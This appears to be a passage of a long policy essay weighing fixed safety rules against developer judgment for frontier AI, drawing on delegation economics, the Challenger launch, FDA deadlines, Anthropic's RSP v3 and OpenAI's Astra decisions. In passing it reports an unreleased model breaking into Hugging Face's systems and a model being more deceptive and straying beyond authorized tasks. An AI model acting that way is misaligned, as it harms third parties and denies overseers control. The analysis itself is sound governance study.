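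The leading AI developers resemble the single large bank more than the many small ones. They are few, and each knows much better than a regulator what a safeguard would cost or how long it would delay a release. Californian and European law also builds on frameworks that companies wrote, so what a developer does voluntarily may influence what it must do later. That gives it a reason to adopt fewer safeguards now, or to exaggerate how difficult they are. Kotowski and colleagues expect a few firms to have some influence, but less than a single firm would.

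The comparison is limited because banks in this analysis do not compete. A developer that can afford strict safeguards might welcome a standard that burdens its rivals, and would then do more than it otherwise would. The regulator in the analysis also knows the public benefit of extra capital. For frontier models, the value of a safeguard depends on the chance and size of harms that nobody has yet observed, so a regulator would remain uncertain of that value even if it learned every company's costs.

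The cost of changing course probably matters more than the exact number of companies. A developer can add a filter to a finished model fairly cheaply, so a regulator can wait and see which filters work. Security for a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, may affect how a company builds its data centers. Changing it later could be very expensive, so requirements of that kind are better candidates for early rules.

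Givati (2014), in *Game Theory and the Structure of Administrative Law*, calls one version of this difficulty the leniency problem. A city that waits until people have moved into a substandard apartment building will hesitate to condemn it, and builders know this. A regulator might likewise hesitate to withdraw an AI model that thousands of businesses relied on. Reviewing the model before release avoids that problem, but by then the developer has paid for training and may have promised the product to customers.

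Waiting can also tempt the regulator to be too strict. Once a company has built a plant, an agency can impose heavy demands because the company cannot easily move. Companies that expect this may invest elsewhere, which Givati calls the holdup problem. An agency can avoid it by committing in advance to a permissive rule. The case for early commitment therefore supports some permissive rules as well as restrictive ones.

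### What could align the developer's interests

A developer has reasons to avoid harm even when most of it would fall on others. If its model contributed to a disaster, it might pay damages, lose customers and face stricter regulation. Its staff and leaders may also care about the victims. Some companies have been more cautious than their own rules required, as Anthropic was when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview.

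The release example shows how strong these influences would have to be. Suppose a disaster that does 100 in harm would cost the developer 30 in damages and 20 in lost business. The developer's share of the harm is then 0.5, and its judgment gives the same results as the rule. If concern for the victims counts for another 30, the share rises to 0.8 and judgment becomes better than the rule. With damages alone, the share is 0.3, which is still enough for judgment to match the rule. Partial alignment therefore makes judgment much safer before it makes it better than the rule.

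The strength of these influences also depends on the kind of harm. Reputation and liability work only if people can trace the harm to a particular model, which might be difficult after a biological attack. Liability also deters the largest disasters least, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Staff conviction does not have these weaknesses, but it matters only if the people who hold it can affect the decision, and outsiders can't easily measure it.

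Bias may even be useful if it makes the developer look harder for evidence. Ball and Gao study an agent who must work to find out which action is best. An agent with little control over the decision has little reason to do this research, so discretion encourages it. They find that, for some levels of effort that research requires, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none. With a biased agent, the principal can forbid the action the agent would choose without research, and loses less by doing so because it is not the action the principal would have chosen.

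For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be to forbid a standard public release unless the company had run the relevant tests. An if-then rule already does much of this, since the developer must pass the required tests before release. But the rule gives the developer less reason to look for dangers that those tests don't cover. A decision-maker who almost always wants to release also has little use for evidence of such dangers, so the argument supports tolerating only a small bias.

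Tighter limits can encourage a different kind of effort. In *Delegation with Endogenous States*, Gerardi, Maestri and Monzón (2024) find that a principal may restrict an agent's discretion to make the agent work harder at improving the situation before choosing an action. A developer that could release a model in almost any condition has less reason to make it safe than one that must first meet a fixed requirement.

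### Biased rule-writers

The people who write rules can be biased too. Companies write their own frameworks, and a company that wants to release its models can choose an easy test or a generous pass mark. Public rule-writers may be captured, meaning that the industry they regulate gains undue influence over them. Kotowski and colleagues note that a captured regulator would weigh costs and benefits differently, but that their comparison of rules and standards would otherwise work the same way. Capture can distort a standard as well as a rule, so it is a reason to prefer judgment only if the rule-writer is more exposed to capture than the decision-maker.

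In the delegation model, the case for a fixed action depends on the rule-writer being less biased than the decision-maker. A rule-writer with bias *r* fixes the action at 0.5 + *r* instead of 0.5, which raises the average loss from 1/12 to 1/12 + *r*². If the two are equally biased, the fixed action always does worse than free discretion, because it has the same bias and also ignores the evidence. With a bias of 0.4 at decision time, the fixed action is better only if the rule-writer's bias is below about 0.28.

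The if-then rule in the release example is more robust. Someone who expects the test to be sound will write "release if the model passes, hold if it fails" as long as they feel at least 15 percent of the harm. A developer that feels 20 percent would write the same rule as an unbiased author. Keeping to the rule would give society an average of 1.89 per model, compared with 1.12 if the developer judged each case. The developer is equally biased either way, but the rule prevents it from using a later-discovered weakness in the test as a reason to ignore a fail.

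A company may also be less biased if it writes the rule before training. At that point, it has spent less on the model, has fewer customers waiting, and does not know whether the rule will hold back its next product. It loses most of that advantage if it can rewrite the rule once it has a finished model that the rule would block.

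## Whether advance commitments hold under pressure

A company that writes its own safety framework can usually rewrite it, and has the most reason to when a finished model breaks one of the rules. Governments face a similar temptation to change their own policies, which economists described decades before any AI company wrote a safety framework.

### Time inconsistency

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government's best plan today may be one it won't want to carry out later. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. One of the paper's examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer nobody to live. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build dams or levees there, because people who believe the announcement will build elsewhere. But once houses are there, the government does better to protect them. People can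 foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build.

The government in this example wants what is best for the public and knows what its policies will do. Time inconsistency is therefore a separate problem from the conflict of interest in the delegation model, and a well-meaning developer can have it too.

Suppose the developer in the release example can build a safeguard into each model during training but can't add it afterwards. The safeguard subtracts 0.2 per model from the developer's payoff and halves the harm from any dangerous model that passes the test. With it, the if-then rule is worth 2.95 per model instead of 2.65, so the developer announces that it will hold back any model without the safeguard. The engineers are short of time and leave it out anyway, and the model passes a sound test. Releasing this model is worth 3.63 on average and holding it is worth nothing, so even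 an unbiased decision-maker will release it. If the engineers expected this, the announcement gave them no reason to build the safeguard.

Kaplow adds, following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, that deciding early lets people settle a rule in calmer times. Someone who decides on the spot may be hurried, or surrounded by people who want a particular answer. Raz's point is that pressure makes people think less clearly, whereas time inconsistency can affect even someone who is thinking clearly.

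### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate. It found that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned the night before the launch against launching in the cold.

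In a conference call that evening, Thiokol advised NASA to wait until the O-rings reached 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. The forecast for the morning was below 30. NASA managers objected strongly, and one complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion the night before a launch. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to think like a manager. The company then withdrew its objection, although its engineers still opposed the launch. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer".

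NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature, but it already had the data to set one. O-rings had heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63 degrees or below, and on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above. The managers looked only at the flights with damage, which hid this pattern. Someone reviewing the records a few months earlier, with no launch waiting, would have had a better chance of noticing it.

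NASA did have another written rule, which failed to stop the Challenger launch. In July 1985, after damage to O-rings on an earlier flight, it placed a formal constraint on launches until engineers dealt with the problem. A manager waived the constraint for six flights in a row and then for Challenger's last flight. The senior officials who approved that launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

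The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to regard O-ring damage as normal while following their official procedures. She disputed the idea that managers had knowingly broken safety rules under pressure. On her account, a calm setting isn't enough to protect a rule, because people can weaken it through a series of exceptions that each seem reasonable.

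### Drug approvals near a deadline

Drug approvals provide disputed statistical evidence about decisions under time pressure. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to review most applications by a deadline. The target is six months for priority drugs and was originally twelve months for others.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up just before the FDA's drug-review deadlines. The odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. Few drugs are withdrawn, so this estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious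 kind, were 4.4 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline.

FDA staff challenged the result in the same journal. They argued that the data misclassified some drugs, and they found no significant difference when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and published revised figures, so the 2008 figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect. They still maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems, and a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues reported the same pattern.

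The deadline may also not be the cause, because reviewers probably take longest over the most difficult drugs, which might have had more safety problems however long the review lasted. If deadlines did cause some of the harm, the mistake was to fix in advance when the FDA would decide, while leaving what it decided to hurried judgment. The FDA could meet a deadline by asking a company for more evidence instead of approving its drug, but the pressure to finish may have made this less likely. An AI developer that announces a launch date before it has completed its tests puts its own reviewers in a similar position.

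### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then rules. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place, and it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not provide them.

The rules worked fairly well at the first demanding threshold, which concerned help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic began applying the required safeguards in May 2025. When it announced version 3 of the policy, Anthropic said the earlier versions had pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

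Version 3, which Anthropic published on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It also turned some of the most demanding requirements, such as security that could stop a government from stealing a model's weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. Anthropic kept every safeguard already in place.

The company gave three reasons for the change:

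- **Unclear thresholds.** Models had come close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology, they passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the evidence didn't establish that the risk was high either.
- **The political climate.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous. Instead, policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth.
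- **Requirements it could not meet alone.** The research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. The new version instead requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that the company grades itself against. Anthropic describes these goals as ambitious but not as hard commitments.

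The commitment to pause had never been absolute. According to GovAI, the original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made this easier by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

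Before Version 3, Anthropic started from strict future requirements and needed a reason to relax them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other developers do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### The argument over version 3

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defends the change as correcting a design mistake. He thinks a company should make a binding commitment only if it is confident that keeping it will be a good idea. Anthropic couldn't be confident years ahead that a pause would be a good idea, because that depends on the evidence of danger, what rivals are doing and how governments would respond. If Anthropic paused alone while its evidence was ambiguous, it might look alarmist and give an advantage to less careful companies.

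Karnofsky also argues that targets work best when they are difficult but achievable. Staff across Anthropic worked hard to make its models resist attempts to extract help with weapons, partly because the policy set that as a goal they could reach. The higher security requirements did not have this effect because nobody saw a realistic way to meet them within a couple of years without stopping development. Teams had to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and ordinary improvements.

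In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts part of this defense. He does not think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, and he credits it for announcing the change before the old policy forced a choice. But people had relied on the commitments. When critics doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, its staff had confidently contradicted them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

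Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, supported version 3 but conceded that the company and many of its staff had made the early commitments sound firmer than they were. Thomas called this poor judgment.

Mowshowitz also objects to how Karnofsky treats the public reaction. Karnofsky had been frustrated that people saw the policy as too sacred to revise. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the enforcement mechanism, because a voluntary commitment binds a company only if breaking it hurts the company. Mowshowitz thinks that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent".

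The dispute is partly about whether Anthropic learned something or simply reached the point where its plan required a large sacrifice. Long before any pause, a promise to pause can motivate staff, reassure critics and encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. By 2026 Anthropic had received many of these benefits but had yet to make most of the sacrifices. Kydland and Prescott's model predicts that a company in this position will want to abandon the promise even if nothing unexpected has happened.

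But Anthropic had also learned that its thresholds were hard to apply and that governments were slow to respond. A company with no conflict of interest might have revised its policy for those reasons. Outsiders can't easily tell the two explanations apart, because both lead to the same revision. The timing is also inconclusive. Anthropic acted before it had to pause for any model, but its leaders thought one might well cross a higher threshold within two years.

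In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund compare three options Anthropic had: keep the commitment and pause when necessary, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the third, partly because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot. They still expect the change to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without matching Anthropic's new reporting.

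### Pressure on the finding itself

Version 3 was also a response to an incentive problem in the if-then rules themselves. When crossing a threshold triggers a pause, a company has a reason to find that its model has not crossed it. Karnofsky described feeling enormous pressure to reach that conclusion, although he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable determinations.

The release example shows how the size of the consequence affects the finding. Suppose the rule is "do not release a dangerous model", and the developer determines whether a model is dangerous. The model has failed a weakened test, so the chance of danger is about 22 percent. If the developer finds the model dangerous, it loses the whole benefit of 5. If it feels less than 23 percent of the harm, it does better to declare the model safe and release it, which is the same cutoff as when it had a free choice. The rule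 has only moved the bias from the decision about release to the determination of danger.

Now suppose a finding of danger requires only a safeguard that costs 1 and prevents the harm. A developer that bears as little as 5 percent of the harm would then make the finding and add the safeguard. A stricter response can therefore give less protection if it discourages the developer from admitting that it is needed.

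Anthropic's record is consistent with this. It applied the safeguards for its lower weapons threshold to all 13 recent models without firm proof that they were needed. It already had those safeguards and could afford them. It concluded that no model had crossed its thresholds for novel weapons or AI research. But those thresholds require greater abilities, so an unbiased company might have reached the same conclusions.

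The AI research threshold shows how difficult this is to judge from outside. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, though it admitted the finding was subjective. Later that month, version 3 replaced the threshold. According to GovAI, a model would have crossed the old one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. To cross the new one, a model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic may have been right both in its finding and in replacing the threshold, but the replacement postponed the point at which a difficult finding would have consequences.

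Anthropic removed much of its reason to avoid an unwelcome finding when it dropped its commitment to pause. It can now publish a report concluding that the risk is high without having to stop. Anthropic may report its findings more honestly as a result, but it again decides for itself how to respond to them. A company can avoid this tradeoff only if someone with less at stake judges whether the threshold has been crossed, or if the threshold depends on a result that leaves little room for interpretation.

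### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also required the company to halt development at the top threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. The first test of this rule came in August 2026, with Astra.

OpenAI paused some internal activities involving Astra on August 7, when it could not rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity, but only those that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this requirement a commitment to pause development.

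OpenAI's pause was partial and so fell short of a halt, but the company could argue that it had kept to the rule. It had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, and the rule required a halt only until the company had specified safeguards. OpenAI could write those safeguards itself, and the framework set no minimum time for doing so. By August 18, some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, but OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads on hold.

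In other respects, OpenAI did more than the rule required. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Fortune called this the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Four days later, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

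OpenAI could end the halt once it was satisfied with its own safeguards, so the halt may be short, and this probably made the Critical finding easier to accept. Astra is therefore a partial exception to the idea that companies avoid findings that hurt their business.

In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework, but on September 1 it placed Astra at the Critical level under the 2025 definitions. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for frontier training, so it made its first decisions about a Critical model while it was changing the rules for such models.

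OpenAI had good reasons to change its 2023 rules. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the company had not been monitoring that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The rules relied on the company's ability to anticipate such dangers, so they needed revision. The measures OpenAI announced with the rewrite, including wider monitoring and stronger isolation of its research systems, were all stricter than before.

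The concern is who controls the revision. Under the 2025 framework, a proposed change goes through the same process as a release. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. The group cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. The company's board can reverse a decision, which is the main check on a change that suits a particular release.

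A framework also depends on the people who apply it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July, a few weeks before the Astra evaluations. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Restraint without a rule

In two other cases in 2026, companies held models back when no clear written rule required it. In the first, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, though its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to.

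The danger was the model's hacking ability, which Anthropic's policy barely addressed. GovAI notes that older versions listed cyber operations as an ability to keep assessing, but never as a formal risk category, and that version 3 removed even those references. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to see catastrophic harm from such operations as unlikely. Less than two months after version 3 appeared, the company judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Strict compliance with the policy would not have prevented a general release, so in this case the company's judgment protected the public better than its rules did.

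In the second case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

It is less clear whether a rule required this decision. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a Critical model, including the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI lists tests that could support such a finding, such as attempts by experts to provoke deception, but presents them as illustrations and sets no pass mark. As published, this was a standard that people had to interpret for the particular model. OpenAI may have had pass marks internally,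 in which case its staff may have been applying a rule that outsiders could not see.

Six weeks before the report, the company had announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. Releasing a model that did badly on alignment tests so soon afterwards would have been embarrassing. The announcement may therefore have influenced the decision even if no rule required it.

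These two cases count against the view that a developer left to its own judgment will always release a model. They do not show how often judgment leads to restraint, because companies have good reason to publicize the models they hold back and little reason to describe failed internal arguments for caution. The sacrifices were also limited. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with added safeguards, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Neither case shows whether a company would give up a product for years, which is roughly what Anthropic feared its old policy might require.

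### What a rewritable rule is worth

A rule that a company can rewrite mainly adds a penalty to some choices. In the release example, suppose the if-then rule forbids release after a fail, but the developer can override it if it accepts some damage to its reputation. It will do so if it gains more from the release than it loses by breaking the rule. The table shows how much different developers would gain from overriding a fail, after subtracting the part of the harm that affects them.

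| Share of harm felt | Gain from overriding a fail on a sound test | Gain from overriding a fail on a weakened test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | None | 0.65 |
| 10 percent | 1.67 | 2.83 |
| None | 5 | 5 |

If the penalty for an override is 1, a developer that feels 20 percent of the harm will keep to the rule. Society then gets an average of 1.89 per model, compared with 1.12 if that developer were free to use its own judgment. A developer that feels only 10 percent will override every fail, and society loses 5 per model, just as it would with no rule. To restrain this developer completely, the penalty would have to exceed 2.83, over half the value of the release. Weak enforcement can therefore help with a mildly biased developer while doing almost nothing about a strongly biased one.

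Several features of a framework can make its commitments harder to abandon. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment, concludes that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival. OpenAI makes the judgment about risk itself, but outsiders can see whether it has announced the adjustment.

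Publicity deters a company from weakening its commitments only if people care about the announcement, and they may care less each time. After version 3, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic should stop calling its plans commitments. A company whose promises people already doubt has less to lose by breaking another, and this can happen even if its earlier revisions were reasonable.

Kydland and Prescott went further, proposing that governments make rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, for example by having new economic rules take effect only after two years. That delay would be too long for frontier AI. It would have kept the AI research threshold that Anthropic replaced in February 2026 in force until 2028, yet the company had revised the replacement twice by July. Making a rule hard to loosen for bad reasons usually makes its mistakes hard to correct as well. The best delay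 for frontier models is probably much shorter, but long enough that a company can't change a rule to release a model it has already tested.

Even without such a delay, a written rule makes a change of course easier to see. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, critics could compare the old and new texts, and the company had to explain itself. If its policy had instead been to pause whenever it judged the risk unacceptable, Anthropic could have reached the same result by judging a particular risk acceptable, and few outsiders would have known that its position had changed.

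The rule can also be useful before anyone rewrites it. Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse stayed in place after the commitment that helped produce them had ended. But filters for one danger may not help with the next, and criticism of a bad revision may come only after the release it allowed. By then, the company may be unable to undo the harm even if it restores the rule.

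## Catastrophic and irreversible harm

Frontier safety frameworks exist mainly for harms that no company could pay for and nobody could undo. In the release example so far, the harm from a dangerous model has been 100, twenty times the benefit of a release. A larger figure changes the right decision even if the same people make it just as often.

### Ten times the harm

If a dangerous model would do 1,000 in harm instead of 100, and everything else stays the same, releasing a model is worthwhile only if its chance of being dangerous is below 0.5 percent. A model that passes the sound test still has a 1.4 percent chance of being dangerous, so the developer should hold it. For every 1,000 models tested, releasing all that pass would bring society 3,650 in benefits and 10,000 in harm, an average net loss of 6.35 per model tested.

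Releasing a model that passes the test is the right policy for any harm up to 365. Above that, the developer should hold the model whatever the test result, so the test has no value. For a pass to justify release at a harm of 1,000, the test would have to flag at least 96.4 percent of dangerous models instead of 90 percent.

Suppose the developer can lose at most 50, counting damages, lost customers and everything else. With a harm of 1,000, it still releases on a pass and holds on a fail, as it did when the harm was 100. After a pass, it has a 1.4 percent chance of losing 50, or an average loss of about 0.7, against a benefit of 5. Society gets −6.35 per model. If the model recognizes the test, society gets −46.15, compared with −1.15 when the harm was 100.

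### What a company cannot lose

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full what a court orders them to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to avoid harm. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability just like one that creates a $30,000 liability. An electric company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

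This affects both whether a company does something risky and how carefully it does it. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, and *L* the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. Suppose a company must pay for any harm it causes and cares only about its average cost. If its assets *y* are smaller than *L*, it will minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead and take too little care. If *y* is small enough, it will take none.

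Shavell found that the lack of care is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes companies pay only if they failed to take proper care. Taking proper care then removes a company's liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. Suppose a safeguard costs 0.5 and halves the chance that a released model causes the disaster. After a pass, the safeguard is worth about 6.85 to society. A developer that is liable for all harm up to 50 saves only 0.34 by adding the safeguard, so it leaves the safeguard out. If the developer is liable only when it leaves the safeguard out, adding it saves 0.68, which is more than the safeguard costs, so the developer adds it.

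The developer then releases the model, although society still loses an average of 2.35 on each release and would be better off if the developer held the model back. The negligence rule has made the developer more careful but has not improved its decision to release. Full liability also gives the developer no reason to reduce the harm from a disaster unless the reduction is very large. A safeguard that cut the harm from 1,000 to 500 would save the developer nothing, because liability for either amount would take all its assets.

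Compulsory insurance could improve the decision whether to go ahead. For a model that had passed, an insurer that knew the odds would charge about 13.7 to cover a harm of 1,000. That is more than the benefit of 5, so the developer would hold back the model. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that insurance weakens the incentive to take care if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are. An insurer of frontier models would also have to price a disaster that has never happened and have enough capital to pay for it.

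A government could instead require companies to have enough assets to cover the harm. This would exclude some companies that are willing to pay the expected cost of their activity but unable to pay for the worst case. It could also regulate safety directly, which works immediately but depends on the regulator knowing what to require. Safety regulation doesn't charge the company for the risk that remains, so the company may still go ahead with the activity too often. Criminal penalties can deter people who have little money to lose, though they are costly to impose.

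Writing the rule earlier does not solve the problem. A developer that can lose only 50 would write "release if the model passes", and society would lose the same 6.35 per model under that rule as under the developer's judgment. Early drafting may reduce the pressure of a launch date, but it doesn't increase what the developer can lose. Concern for the victims isn't limited by what the developer can lose, so a developer that stood to lose 50 itself would hold the model back after a pass if it also gave the victims' losses at least 32 percent of their full weight.

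### Power to tighten and power to loosen

Higher stakes do not always strengthen the case for judgment, even though more depends on getting each case right. When the harm from a dangerous release is above 50, a developer without a test should hold every model. A perfect test also prevents every dangerous release, so it is worth 4.5 per model whether the harm is 100 or 1,000.

A wrong release, by contrast, leaves society worse off by 95 when the harm is 100 and by 995 when it is 1,000. The loss is the same whether a bad rule or a biased decision-maker causes it. When the harm is 1,000, one wrong release cancels out the benefit of 199 safe ones.

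The baseline is the rule "release on a pass, hold on a fail" with a sound test. The table shows the most society could gain or lose per model tested if someone could depart from that rule in one direction only. The gains assume this person always knows which models are dangerous, and the losses assume they always choose wrongly.

| Power | Harm | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| To hold models that pass | 100 | 0.95 | 3.60 |
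| To hold models that pass | 1,000 | 9.95 | 3.60 |
| To release models that fail | 100 | 0.90 | 8.55 |
| To release models that fail | 1,000 | 0.90 | 89.55 |

As the harm grows, allowing a decision-maker only to tighten the rule can do more good, while the damage it can do stays the same. Allowing them to loosen the rule can do far more damage as the harm grows, with no added benefit. At a harm of 1,000, even refusing every release without looking at the evidence would improve on this rule by 6.35 per model.

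All these figures depend on the assumption that holding a model does society no harm beyond the loss of its benefits. If holding could itself lead to a disaster, the power to tighten would also carry a large risk.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The size of a harm and its permanence are separate problems. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, although it can't reverse damage the model has already done. If the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

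Economists first studied irreversible decisions in connection with land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be. Development is permanent, but a government that preserves the land can develop it later. If people may learn more in the meantime, preservation has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

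Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined plans for a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

In the release example, suppose the harm is 100, the model has passed a sound test, and release would be permanent. Immediate release is worth 3.63 on average, so a developer that looked only at the average would go ahead. But suppose six more months of research would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 5 to 4.5. The model is 98.6 percent likely to be safe, so waiting is worth 4.44 on average. Waiting is better as long as it reduces the benefit by less than about a quarter.

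If the harm is 1,000, immediate release is worth −8.70, a permanent ban is worth 0, and waiting is still worth 4.44. Quasi-option value is therefore a reason against a permanent ban as well as against immediate release.

The argument for waiting depends on the developer learning something in the meantime. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists the opportunity to gather new information as a necessary condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the developer learned nothing in the six months, it would face the same choice with a smaller benefit. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that the option value of waiting cannot exceed the value of the information in the whole decision, which is never more than 4.5 per model in the release example.

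Hanemann adds that some of these conclusions change when the choice is how much to develop instead of all or nothing. Many releases are also a matter of degree. A developer can give a model to a hundred users, then to ten thousand, and learn from each step while most of the decision remains open. It may learn more from limited access than from waiting, because some faults appear only in real use.

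Either a rule or a standard can preserve the option to wait. A rule such as "Hold until an outside team has repeated the tests" preserves it, while a promise to release within 30 days of a passing result gives it up. The developer may still find it hard to write down in advance what it should do once the new evidence arrives.

### Precaution against the worst case

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) tries to turn such reasoning into principles for regulators. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he proposes that they pay for an option to prevent it later. For catastrophes, he separately proposes taking precautions against the worst case.

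*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for this second principle, two of which involve predictable mistakes by people deciding under pressure. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. A 1.4 percent chance of danger may sound reassuring, but if the harm is 1,000 units, the expected loss is about 14. Politicians may also delay a precaution without good reason when its burdens are immediate and its benefits come much later. Both mistakes support writing precautions down early.

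The third reason is the difference between risk, where people can estimate the chances, and uncertainty, where they can't. Without an estimate of the chance of danger, nobody can calculate the average value of a release. A decision-maker can still compare the worst outcomes, which in the release example are 0 for holding and −995 for releasing. That comparison supports a cautious default, but a rule-writer can't use it to choose a particular pass mark.

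In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects a stronger form of precaution, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who creates a potential risk and requires regulation even when nobody can show that harm is likely. He objects that this principle "leads in no directions at all", because inaction and strict regulation also create risks and so are forbidden too. For example, a ban on any model that can find unknown software flaws would have kept Claude Mythos Preview from the partners that used it for cyber defense.

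### When holding back is dangerous

In the release example, the only loss from holding a model is the forgone benefit of 5. If the harm is 1,000 and the model has passed, releasing it loses 8.70 on average. Holding it is therefore better unless doing so causes more than 8.70 in other damage, for instance by leaving hospitals open to attacks that the model would have helped to stop. If the harm is only 100, holding is needlessly cautious and loses 3.63 on average for each model that passed, even without such damage.

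A halt could also let a less careful developer take the lead, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment to pause. If a rival released a similar model without testing it, society would lose 95 on average, assuming a harm of 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of danger. Society would lose 8.70 on average from the release of the tested model, so releasing it is better than halting if doing so reduces the chance of the rival's release by more than about 9 percentage points.

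The argument therefore depends on whether one release prevents another. If the rival will release its model regardless, a second release only adds to the danger and may speed the rival up. Evidence about such effects is hard to find, and a developer that wants to release its model only has to persuade itself that doing so will make a modest difference. Every developer that thinks it is more careful than the others can make the same argument.

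An agreement that held back all the leading developers at the same time would remove most of this objection. In September 2026, Anthropic supported a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", because it wants research on alignment and security to advance faster than the models' abilities.

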